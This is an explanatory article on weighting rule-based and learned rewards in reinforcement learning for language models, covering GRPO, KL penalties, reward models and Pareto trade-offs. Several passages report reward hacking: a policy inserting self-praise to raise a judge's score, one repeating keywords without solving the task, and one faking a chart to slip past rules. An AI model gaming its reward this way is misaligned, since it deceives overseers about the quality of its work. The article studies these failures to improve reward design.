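# Weighting rule-based and learned rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

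## What are rule-based and learned rewards, and why are they combined?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function gives each action a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The language model is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each response it could give to a prompt. A whole response usually counts as one action and receives one reward.

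Rewards for text come in two main kinds. A *rule-based reward* comes from a fixed check, such as an answer match, a unit test or a word limit, and is usually 0 or 1. A *learned reward* comes from a trained model and is usually a graded score. That model may be a reward model, trained specifically to score responses using examples of better and worse ones, or a general language model used as a judge.

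Many ordinary requests call for both kinds of reward. Someone who asks for a slogan of at most 15 words wants a good slogan that stays within the limit. A line of code can count the words, but nobody has a rule for recognising a good slogan, so quality is scored with a learned reward. Training on both aims at once requires combining the two scores into one, usually by adding them with fixed weights. The weights help determine whether the model learns to write well, to obey the limit, or to raise one score at the expense of the other.

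### One prompt, four slogans

For a prompt such as "Write a slogan of at most 15 words for a neighbourhood bakery", a training step samples several responses from the policy, scores them, compares the scores and adjusts the model. The table shows four responses to this prompt with invented scores. The last three columns give *advantages*, the signed numbers that set how strongly the update reinforces or suppresses each response.

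| Response | Words | Rule | Learned | Advantage, rule only | Advantage, learned only | Advantage, plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and charming | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.00 | +0.82 | +1.39 |
| Short and flat | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | −1.15 | +0.28 |
| Charming, too long | 22 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | +1.15 | −0.28 |
| Rambling, too long | 40 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.00 | −0.82 | −1.39 |

The advantages follow the formula of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm that compares each response with the others in its group:

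$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt. With the rule alone, the flat slogan gains as much as the charming one. The learned reward alone most strongly reinforces a slogan that breaks the limit. The plain sum ranks the four slogans sensibly, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If the learned scores were doubled, the charming 22-word slogan would rank above the flat one that kept the limit.

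*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the aim of maximising the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient of $J$, the direction of steepest improvement, is the average of each response's reward times the gradient of its log-probability. Training can therefore sample responses and push each one's probability up in proportion to its reward, but this estimate of the gradient is noisy. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, every sampled response gets a large push upwards, which obscures the small differences between them. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate steadier. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead compares each response's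 reward with the mean of its group, which saves the memory that the second network would occupy.

The update itself has two brakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, gives the quantity that GRPO maximises for each prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

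The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the slightly older copy of the policy that produced it. Clipping this ratio to a band around 1 removes the gain from changing the probability of one response very far in a single update.

The other restraint is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy, with coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically a frozen copy from before this training. DeepSeek estimates the distance from each response as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek constrained the policy only loosely, setting $\beta$ to 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest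 policy every 400 steps. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set $\beta$ to 0.1, a hundred times as high, to keep their model from drifting into degenerate text that a judge scores highly.

### Where a graded score comes from

A word counter needs no training. A reward model does, and its usual raw material is pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. It takes the probability that response $y_c$ beats response $y_r$ for prompt $x$ to be $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73%, and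 a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

with $y_c$ the preferred response of each pair and $y_r$ the rejected one.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This matters little in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. The spread of the scores is a bigger problem, because nothing in the loss makes one point from the reward model equal in value to one passed unit test. Whoever adds the two rewards therefore has to choose a weight that sets how much one counts relative to the other.

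A reward model can also learn to approximate another language model's preferences, which in turn approximate people's. For its helpfulness reward, *DeepSeek-R1* used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the two responses in each pair four times, in random order. It kept pairs whose average score gap exceeded 1 and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply learn to favor long answers. This produced 66,000 pairs.

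A judge model scores outputs against written criteria, without preference training. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries for a retrieval system, and used a frozen language model to score each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria that finance experts helped write. They checked the judge against expert labels on roughly 100 examples before using it in training.

### What each reward gets wrong

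Rule-based and learned rewards make different kinds of errors. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced HERO, a method in which the rule fixes the range of the learned score. The paper also measured these errors on 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to verify. Three language models answered each problem, and the researchers ran several checkers on the 750 responses. To compare a reward model with rules that return yes or no, they counted a response as accepted when the reward model's score reached a threshold.

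| Checker | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Better rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The strictest rule almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects nine in ten correct answers, typically because their notation differs from the reference. The reward model at its lowest threshold accepts nearly all correct answers, but also almost half of the wrong ones. Half of the benchmark's problems were chosen for answer formats that checkers often misjudge and the other half for difficulty, so the rule's recall should be higher than 10% on ordinary problems.

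In the table, the better rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the reward model does at threshold 7, and no threshold in the comparison brought the reward model's accuracy above 75.6%. A good rule is therefore the better judge of plain correctness. But the recall figures imply that, at threshold 1, at least 23 of every 100 correct answers get credit from the reward model and not from the better rule. The reward model also ranks responses that a rule would treat as equal, and it works where no rule exists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this sort of training, concludes that developers should make a task checkable by a program wherever they can, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run.

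Training makes errors of both kinds worse than a one-off test would suggest, because the policy changes in response to them. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without raising, or while lowering, the quality it was meant to measure. If a reward model accepts wrong answers, the policy can learn to produce them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how software environments react to an agent. During training, the policy learned to insert phrases praising its own output, such as a remark that an operation had completed with all fields correct, and the judge's scores went up.

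DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. But rule-based rewards ignore any quality that the rules don't check. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using only programmatic checks of constraints such as length, keywords and format. On a test with new constraints, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. The quality scores come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and are subject to its errors, but the drop was large and quality fell in all five configurations.

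*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of such a reply. A trained model was asked to solve a word problem about the price of flowers while including certain keywords, highlighting some sections and writing at least 972 words. It repeated the keywords in bold over and over and gave no solution.

In *policy collapse*, the policy converges on a narrow set of poor outputs and loses the variety it needs to learn better ones, whereas a policy that hacks its reward may still write varied text and collect rising rewards. Collapse can have causes unrelated to how the rewards are weighted. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training collapsed quickly when each long interaction was split into many training examples with the same beginning, and that keeping one example per interaction fixed the problem.

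### When the whole group gets the same score

Even a rule that never errs provides no training signal when it gives every response in a group the same reward. Such a group is a *saturated group*. Suppose all four bakery slogans run over 15 words, so each receives a reward of 0. The mean is then 0, and so is every deviation from it. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero. The group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even if one slogan has 16 words and another has 60. The same happens when all four pass.

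Saturation is common with *sparse* rewards, which give most responses the same value. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses saturates with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bansal and colleagues calculate that this probability is 43% for a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$ and groups of eight. Larger groups saturate less often but take more computation. The formula also implies that the prompts the model handles worst are among those most likely to provide no learning signal.

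In a small coding experiment, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often every response in a group has an advantage of zero (*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*). They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 200 examples from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with a group of four responses per problem. During training, 83% of responses scored zero, and 74% of groups had all-zero advantages. If every problem had been equally hard, an 83% failure rate would have given only about 47% of groups all-zero advantages. The gap suggests that successes were concentrated on some problems while others had none, which is roughly what one would expect from a weak model on exercises of uneven difficulty.

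Singh and colleagues call the second measure the frequency of "advantage collapse". Work on combining several rewards uses the same phrase when different combinations of rewards end up with the same advantage, so the term "saturated group" avoids confusion.

The second reason for adding a learned reward is that it is *dense*, meaning it gives nearly every response a different value. It can rank four overlong slogans that the word counter scores the same, so the group yields an update again. However small its weight in the formula, the learned reward alone determines the direction of the update in such a group, so its mistakes affect the update too.

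How much a denser reward helps depends on the reward. In the query-rewriting experiments of Bansal and colleagues, a binary reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, while a graded blend of retrieval score and judge score varied within 44%, giving the model nearly seven times as many groups to learn from. The other 56% still provided no learning signal, probably because a judge that awards only 0, 1 or 2 per criterion produces many ties. Under the binary reward, all eight responses scored zero in 18.34% of groups. If that figure and the 6.5% come from the same run, every response passed in most of the groups where the binary reward did not vary.

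"Dense" has a second sense in this literature. Some researchers use it for a reward given at every step or token of a response, and "sparse" for one given only at the end. Dense rewards in this second sense are better called per-step or per-token. A reward model that gives one slogan 0.8 and another 0.2 is dense only in the first sense, because its scores are graded but each applies to a whole slogan. Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a response, so a graded score can show which slogan was better but not which words made it better.

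### Training recipes that use both

Developers have combined rule-based and learned rewards since at least 2024. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of maths models from that year, whose developers combined a binary correctness reward with a score from a trained reward model. More recent recipes differ in what they mix, and some mix less than their formulas suggest.

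In the final training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the total reward is an unweighted sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and a reward for keeping to one language, but these terms largely apply to different prompts. Maths, code and logic prompts get rule-based checks of accuracy and format, while general prompts get the reward model plus a format check. Correctness on a maths prompt is therefore never traded off against the reward model's score. DeepSeek also used the learned, preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the developers found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another large open model, explicitly divides its training framework into tasks with verifiable rewards and tasks without.

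Other developers score the same response with both types of reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* puts a judge's marks on five dimensions and a binary check on a common scale with a maximum of 25, then combines them at a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are weights of 0.9 and 0.1, passing the check adds 2.5 points to the total, while one extra mark on each of the judge's five dimensions adds 4.5. The check is available for only part of the data. Its developers describe it as an anchor against reward hacking, which is plausible, but they introduced it together with two other defences, so its effect is hard to isolate.

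*CogEvol* (2026), on generating teaching material, comes closer to an even balance for slides, with weights of 0.6 for a vision model's verdict and 0.4 for a set of geometric rules. Both are scored from 0 to 5, which shows that rule-based rewards can be graded rather than pass/fail. The rules went through five versions, each of which closed a loophole the policy had just found. In one case, the policy had faked a chart with styled text to avoid the rules for charts.

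Pyatkin and colleagues used a conditional bonus instead of adding the two rewards together as the others do. A response that satisfies at least one constraint gains an extra 1 if the reward model scores it above 7 and loses 0.5 otherwise. A response that satisfies none gets no adjustment. With a single constraint worth 1 point, the possible totals are 2, 0.5 and 0. The threshold of 7 reflects only that the reward model's average score was near 7, which is consistent with the arbitrary zero point of such models.

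The table shows results for the starting model, for training on the rule alone and for training on the mixture. The first two columns measure whether responses satisfy familiar and new types of constraint, and AlpacaEval 2 measures general response quality, with a model as judge.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule-based reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
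| Rule plus reward-model bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Mixing the rewards restored most of the lost quality, but it lost more than half of the rule's gains on familiar constraints and about three quarters of its gains on new ones. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the mixture, because the mixed run used 8 responses per prompt instead of the standard 16, and its figures come from step 1,100, while the standard runs typically went to about 2,000.

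## What does a weighted sum of the two rewards ask the model to do?

Mathematics can separate the effect of mixing two rewards from the other settings of a training run. One leaves the training algorithm aside and works out which policy would score highest if training succeeded completely. For each response, the combined reward is

$$R = w\, r_{\text{rule}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{learned}}$$

where $w$ is the *nominal weight*, the coefficient that a developer writes into the formula. Researchers call the step from several rewards to one number *scalarisation*. Most studies that align language models to several objectives take this step in some form, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), and a fixed weighted sum is the simplest version.

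The weight $w$ sets how much a pass counts relative to the learned reward. A pass adds $w$ to the total and each point of learned reward adds $1-w$, so a pass is worth $w/(1-w)$ points of learned reward. That is a quarter of a point at $w = 0.2$, one point at $w = 0.5$, and four points at $w = 0.8$.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the quantity to maximise for a prompt is the average reward minus that penalty:

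$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Exactly one policy maximises it. That policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{R/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ works out as

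$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]}{\beta} + \log Z = \log Z - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ reaches its maximum only at $\pi^*$, and maximising the penalised reward means matching a target distribution. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit, which guarantees that $Z$ is finite.

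The constant drops out when one compares two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(R_A - R_B)/\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

### Two responses and a switch

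Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely at the start. Response A passes the rule and has a learned score of 0.2. Response B fails the rule and has a learned score of 0.9. Their totals are

$$R_A = 0.2 + 0.8w, \qquad R_B = 0.9 - 0.9w, \qquad R_A - R_B = 1.7w - 0.7$$

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the higher total. It switches from B to A at $w = 0.7/1.7$, or about 0.41, where a pass is worth 0.7 points of learned reward, exactly the quality gap between the two. With a penalty, the probability of A is $\sigma\big((1.7w - 0.7)/\beta\big)$, which gives:

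| Weight on the rule, $w$ | Probability of A, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 26% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.40 | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 0.45 | 66% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 95% | over 99.99% |

A smaller $\beta$ makes the switch sharper. The probability of A climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of weights about $2.6\beta$ wide, which is 0.26 for the largest $\beta$ in the table and 0.026 for the smallest. A developer who tries weights in steps of 0.1 could step over most of the transition and conclude that the model either ignores the rule or ignores quality. (These values of $\beta$ don't carry over directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group.)

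The even point also depends on the reference model. If B is ten times as likely as A under that model, the even point moves from 0.41 to 0.48 at $\beta = 0.05$ but hardly moves at $\beta = 0.001$.

With $w = 1$, only the rule counts, so all passing responses get the same reward. The ratios of their probabilities therefore stay the same as in the reference model, however small $\beta$ becomes. Dymetman shows that in the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0, the optimum is the reference model restricted to passing responses. Charming and flat slogans that keep to the word limit would appear in the same proportions as in the reference model.

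Even a small learned component breaks those ties. At $w = 0.9$, two passing slogans whose learned scores differ by 0.1 have totals that differ by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.05$, that difference multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring slogan by 1.2. At $\beta = 0.001$, it multiplies them by about 22,000. So a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward can be negligible or decisive, depending on $\beta$.

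A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and a small $\beta$ can then favour a policy with less varied responses. Dymetman compares candidate policies for a prompt with five responses, three of them valid. One keeps the valid responses in their original proportions but puts 7% of its probability on invalid ones. Another puts 88% on a single valid response and only 2% on invalid ones. In his example, the concentrated policy has the higher penalised reward when $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because five extra percentage points of valid output then outweigh the lost variety.

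### The Pareto frontier

Each policy is a point on a plot of average pass rate against average learned score. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines one policy as *Pareto-dominating* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Moving along the frontier to a higher pass rate always lowers the average learned score.

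If any probability distribution over responses counts as a policy, the set of achievable points is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A model can reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the two policies for each response, because its average rewards are then a mix of the two policies' averages, weighted by how often it follows each. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general result that stochastic policies make the achievable set a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that its corners correspond to deterministic policies.

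Maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards means moving a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights, outward across the plot until it last touches the achievable set. If the set is convex, every point on the frontier maximises the sum for some choice of weights. If the frontier had a dent, no choice of weights would select the points inside it.

Papers seem to disagree about whether dents, the non-convex regions of the frontier, are a problem. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss these regions, and *ParetoHqD* (2025) states that on a concave frontier only the endpoints maximise a weighted sum. *Panacea* (2024) offers a proof that weighted sums recover the entire frontier for language models under what it calls practical assumptions. Both arguments use the same geometry but differ on which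 policies are available. Choosing at random between two policies fills every dent, but one network with one set of parameters may not be able to imitate that random choice, and training may not find the parameters even if they exist. The proofs do not settle how dented the frontiers of real language models are, which is an empirical question.

Without a KL penalty, a weighted sum cannot single out a policy partway along a straight section of the frontier, even if the frontier has no dents. In the two-response example, the frontier is a straight line from A, with a pass rate of 1 and quality of 0.2, to B, with a pass rate of 0 and quality of 0.9. Every weight except 0.41 selects either A or B. At 0.41, A, B and every mixture of them total 0.53, so no weight singles out a policy that passes 70% of the time.

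This happens with any pass/fail rule. Every response to a prompt has a rule-based reward of 0 or 1, so the frontier for that prompt is a straight line from the best passing response to the best failing one. (If the best passing response also has the highest quality, the two rewards don't conflict and the frontier is a single point.) The weight at which the best response switches from failing to passing depends on the quality gap between the two. Gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 give switches at 0.09, 0.23 and 0.41. The pass rate over a whole dataset can therefore rise gradually with $w$ even though the best response to each prompt changes abruptly. Equal steps in the weight may not produce equal steps along the frontier, and *SURF* (2026) addresses how to choose weights that spread the solutions evenly.

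The KL penalty lets a weight select a mixture. At $\beta = 0.05$, a weight of about 0.437 gives A a probability of 70%. The user then gets a dull slogan within the limit 70% of the time and a charming slogan that breaks it the other 30%, so the average looks like a compromise even though no single response is one.

Other ways of combining the averages can also reach the middle of a straight frontier. Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* favours, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best value attainable on each objective. With equal weights, it would select A 59% of the time in this example. A developer could also set a minimum pass rate with a constraint whose multiplier acts as an adjustable weight. Both methods choose among mixtures of A and B, because the example has no better option.

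### When the learned score has no ceiling

If the learned reward lies between 0 and 1, any weight above 0.5 makes every passing response outrank every failing one, because a pass then adds more to the sum than the learned reward can. Without a ceiling on the learned reward, no weight below 1 guarantees this. A failing response outranks A when its learned score exceeds $(0.2 + 0.8w)/(1-w)$, which is 1.2 at $w = 0.5$, 9.2 at $w = 0.9$ and 99.2 at $w = 0.99$. Subtracting a fixed penalty for failure has the same weakness, since eleven extra points of learned reward outweigh a penalty of ten. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to linear sums because they let gains in helpfulness offset violations of safety, legality or privacy that should be non-negotiable.

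The raw scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model have no upper limit. A response with a 99% chance of being preferred to another scores 4.6 points higher, and one with a 99.99% chance scores 9.2 points higher. The score can therefore keep rising long after the difference has stopped mattering to a reader.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably limit such a score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. The error has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that in this case some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, without being any better than it.

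Such a policy produces extreme responses, but very rarely. Suppose the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 200 gains at least 5 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.04. Targeting scores above a million instead gives at least the same gain with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001.

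Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models and found mostly light tails, though one gave ambiguous results on random text. In an automated search for high-scoring text, even the best result was of little use. Producing it 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 points, with a divergence of about 13. A model with a finite context window has a finite set of possible inputs, so its score has a maximum, but that maximum may be too high to be a useful safeguard.

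Even when learned scores have light tails, the optimum can favour responses that fail the rule. Suppose passing and failing responses are equally common and their learned scores follow normal distributions with the same mean, but with a standard deviation of 1 for passing responses and 1.2 for failing ones. At $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum favours failing responses by a factor of about $e^{12}$, or 160,000. Weakening the KL penalty increases this factor, because the exponent from the rule grows in proportion to $1/\beta$, while the exponent from the spread of learned scores grows in proportion to $1/\beta^2$.

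### Putting a ceiling on the score

A bounded transform of the learned score removes the problem. The logistic function $\sigma$, for example, maps any score to between 0 and 1, so a rule weight above 0.5 again keeps the learned score from outweighing the rule. The bound has to apply to each response because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a policy can reach a bound on the average reward with rare extreme scores.

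Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transform from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, whose score is $r^{\text{ref}}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$. The aim is to sample from the reference model's responses on condition that they are good, so the target is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, P(\text{good} \mid y)$. The KL-regularised optimum with $\beta = 1$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{u(y)}$, where $u$ is the reward used in training. The two match if

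$$u = \log P(\text{good} \mid y) = \log \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$$

This *log-sigmoid* reward flattens towards a ceiling of 0 for scores well above the reference and falls almost in a straight line, without a floor, for scores below it. For two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

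The transform also changes what a sum of rewards means. If judgements of two properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. Adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of that product, so the sum measures whether the response is good on both properties. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% probability of being good on each property with one that has probabilities of 45% and 99%. The raw scores have equal sums, but the transformed sum makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other.

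Wang and colleagues combined two learned rewards, but the same reasoning applies to a rule. If the rule never errs, a failing response has a probability of 0 of being good, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no learned score can make up for the failure. If one in ten rejected responses is acceptable, a failure multiplies the probability of being good by 0.1. If we treat the quality scores in the two-response example as probabilities, A then gets 0.2 and B gets 0.09.

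*C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules with language models, has the same "all must be good" aim but uses other methods. One is the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any reward is zero. Another is a smooth approximation to the minimum, which puts almost all of the gradient on the weakest property.

### Tests of bounded rewards

In 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, with reward models of 220 million parameters. On each goal separately, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to two evaluators. For the combination, they counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both goals. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best of the nine weighted sums of raw scores they tried. It did so even when the trained model was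 still close to the starting model, where little reward hacking is possible, which supports their view that the "both" effect contributed.

Choosing the reference scores replaces choosing a weight, because a lower reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner and shifts the training effort to the other. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 hurt performance, so the method needs both.

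The log-sigmoid did less well in a later comparison. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on general chat prompts. The table gives some of their results after one pass through the data. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10. A language model judged both.

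| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no RL | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on a reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid, centred on a reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid avoided the breakdown that the raw score caused, but its win rate ended slightly below the starting model's. The plain sigmoid, which has both a lower and an upper bound, did best. Bounding the reward was not enough, since clipping also does this and failed completely. One likely reason is that the clipping range follows the running mean, so a policy that inflates its scores also raises the upper bound. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rate declined under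 minimum-maximum rescaling but not under the sigmoid.

These experiments used a single learned reward on dialogue data, without a pass/fail rule. The sigmoid's benefit also depended on the algorithm and the model. With GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO did slightly better with the raw score, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's advantage under PPO to steadier training of the baseline network, which GRPO doesn't have.

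## What does a weight do once rewards are normalised within a group?

The best policy for a weighted sum of rewards depends on the weights, the rewards' scales and the KL penalty. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes a weight's effect.

Write the total reward of response $i$ as $S_i = \sum_k w_k r_{k,i}$, where $w_k$ is the nominal weight of reward $k$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the advantage is

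$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\mathrm{std}(S)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

Each reward contributes its deviation from its own group mean, multiplied by its weight and divided by a number that is the same for every reward and every response in the group. A reward that hardly varies within the group therefore contributes little, however high its average.

### Effective weight

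The variance of the total splits exactly into one part per reward, $\mathrm{var}(S) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{cov}(r_k, S)$. Dividing each part by the whole gives the *effective weight*, the share of the variation in total reward that one reward accounts for:

$$e_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{cov}(r_k, S)}{\mathrm{var}(S)}$$

Effective weights add up to 100%. For the four bakery slogans, the plain sum gives the rule-based reward an effective weight of 77% and the learned reward 23%, although both have a nominal weight of 1.

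If the rewards are uncorrelated within the group, the formula simplifies to $w_k^2\sigma_k^2 / \sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$. Suppose one response in eight passes the rule, so the rule-based reward has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the learned scores have a standard deviation of 2. With equal nominal weights, the rule accounts for about 2.7% of the variance. Weights of 0.9 for the rule and 0.1 for the learned scores raise the rule's share to about 69%. The table shows how the share changes with the number of passes, with the standard deviation of the learned scores fixed at 2.

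| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation of the rule | Rule's share, equal weights | Rule's share, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 2.7% | 69% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 4.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.9% | 84% |

A fixed nominal weight thus gives different effective weights on different prompts, and the effective weights drift during training as pass rates change.

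*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same imbalance through the correlation between each reward and the advantage. A reward's effective weight is this correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the weighted reward and divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the equal-weight example with one pass, the correlation is 0.16 for the rule-based reward and 0.99 for the learned reward.

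Effective weight measures variance, a squared quantity, so it can understate how much a rare event matters to an individual response. With an effective weight of 2.7%, a pass still adds 0.49 to a response's advantage relative to a fail, about half the 0.99 added by a learned score one standard deviation higher.

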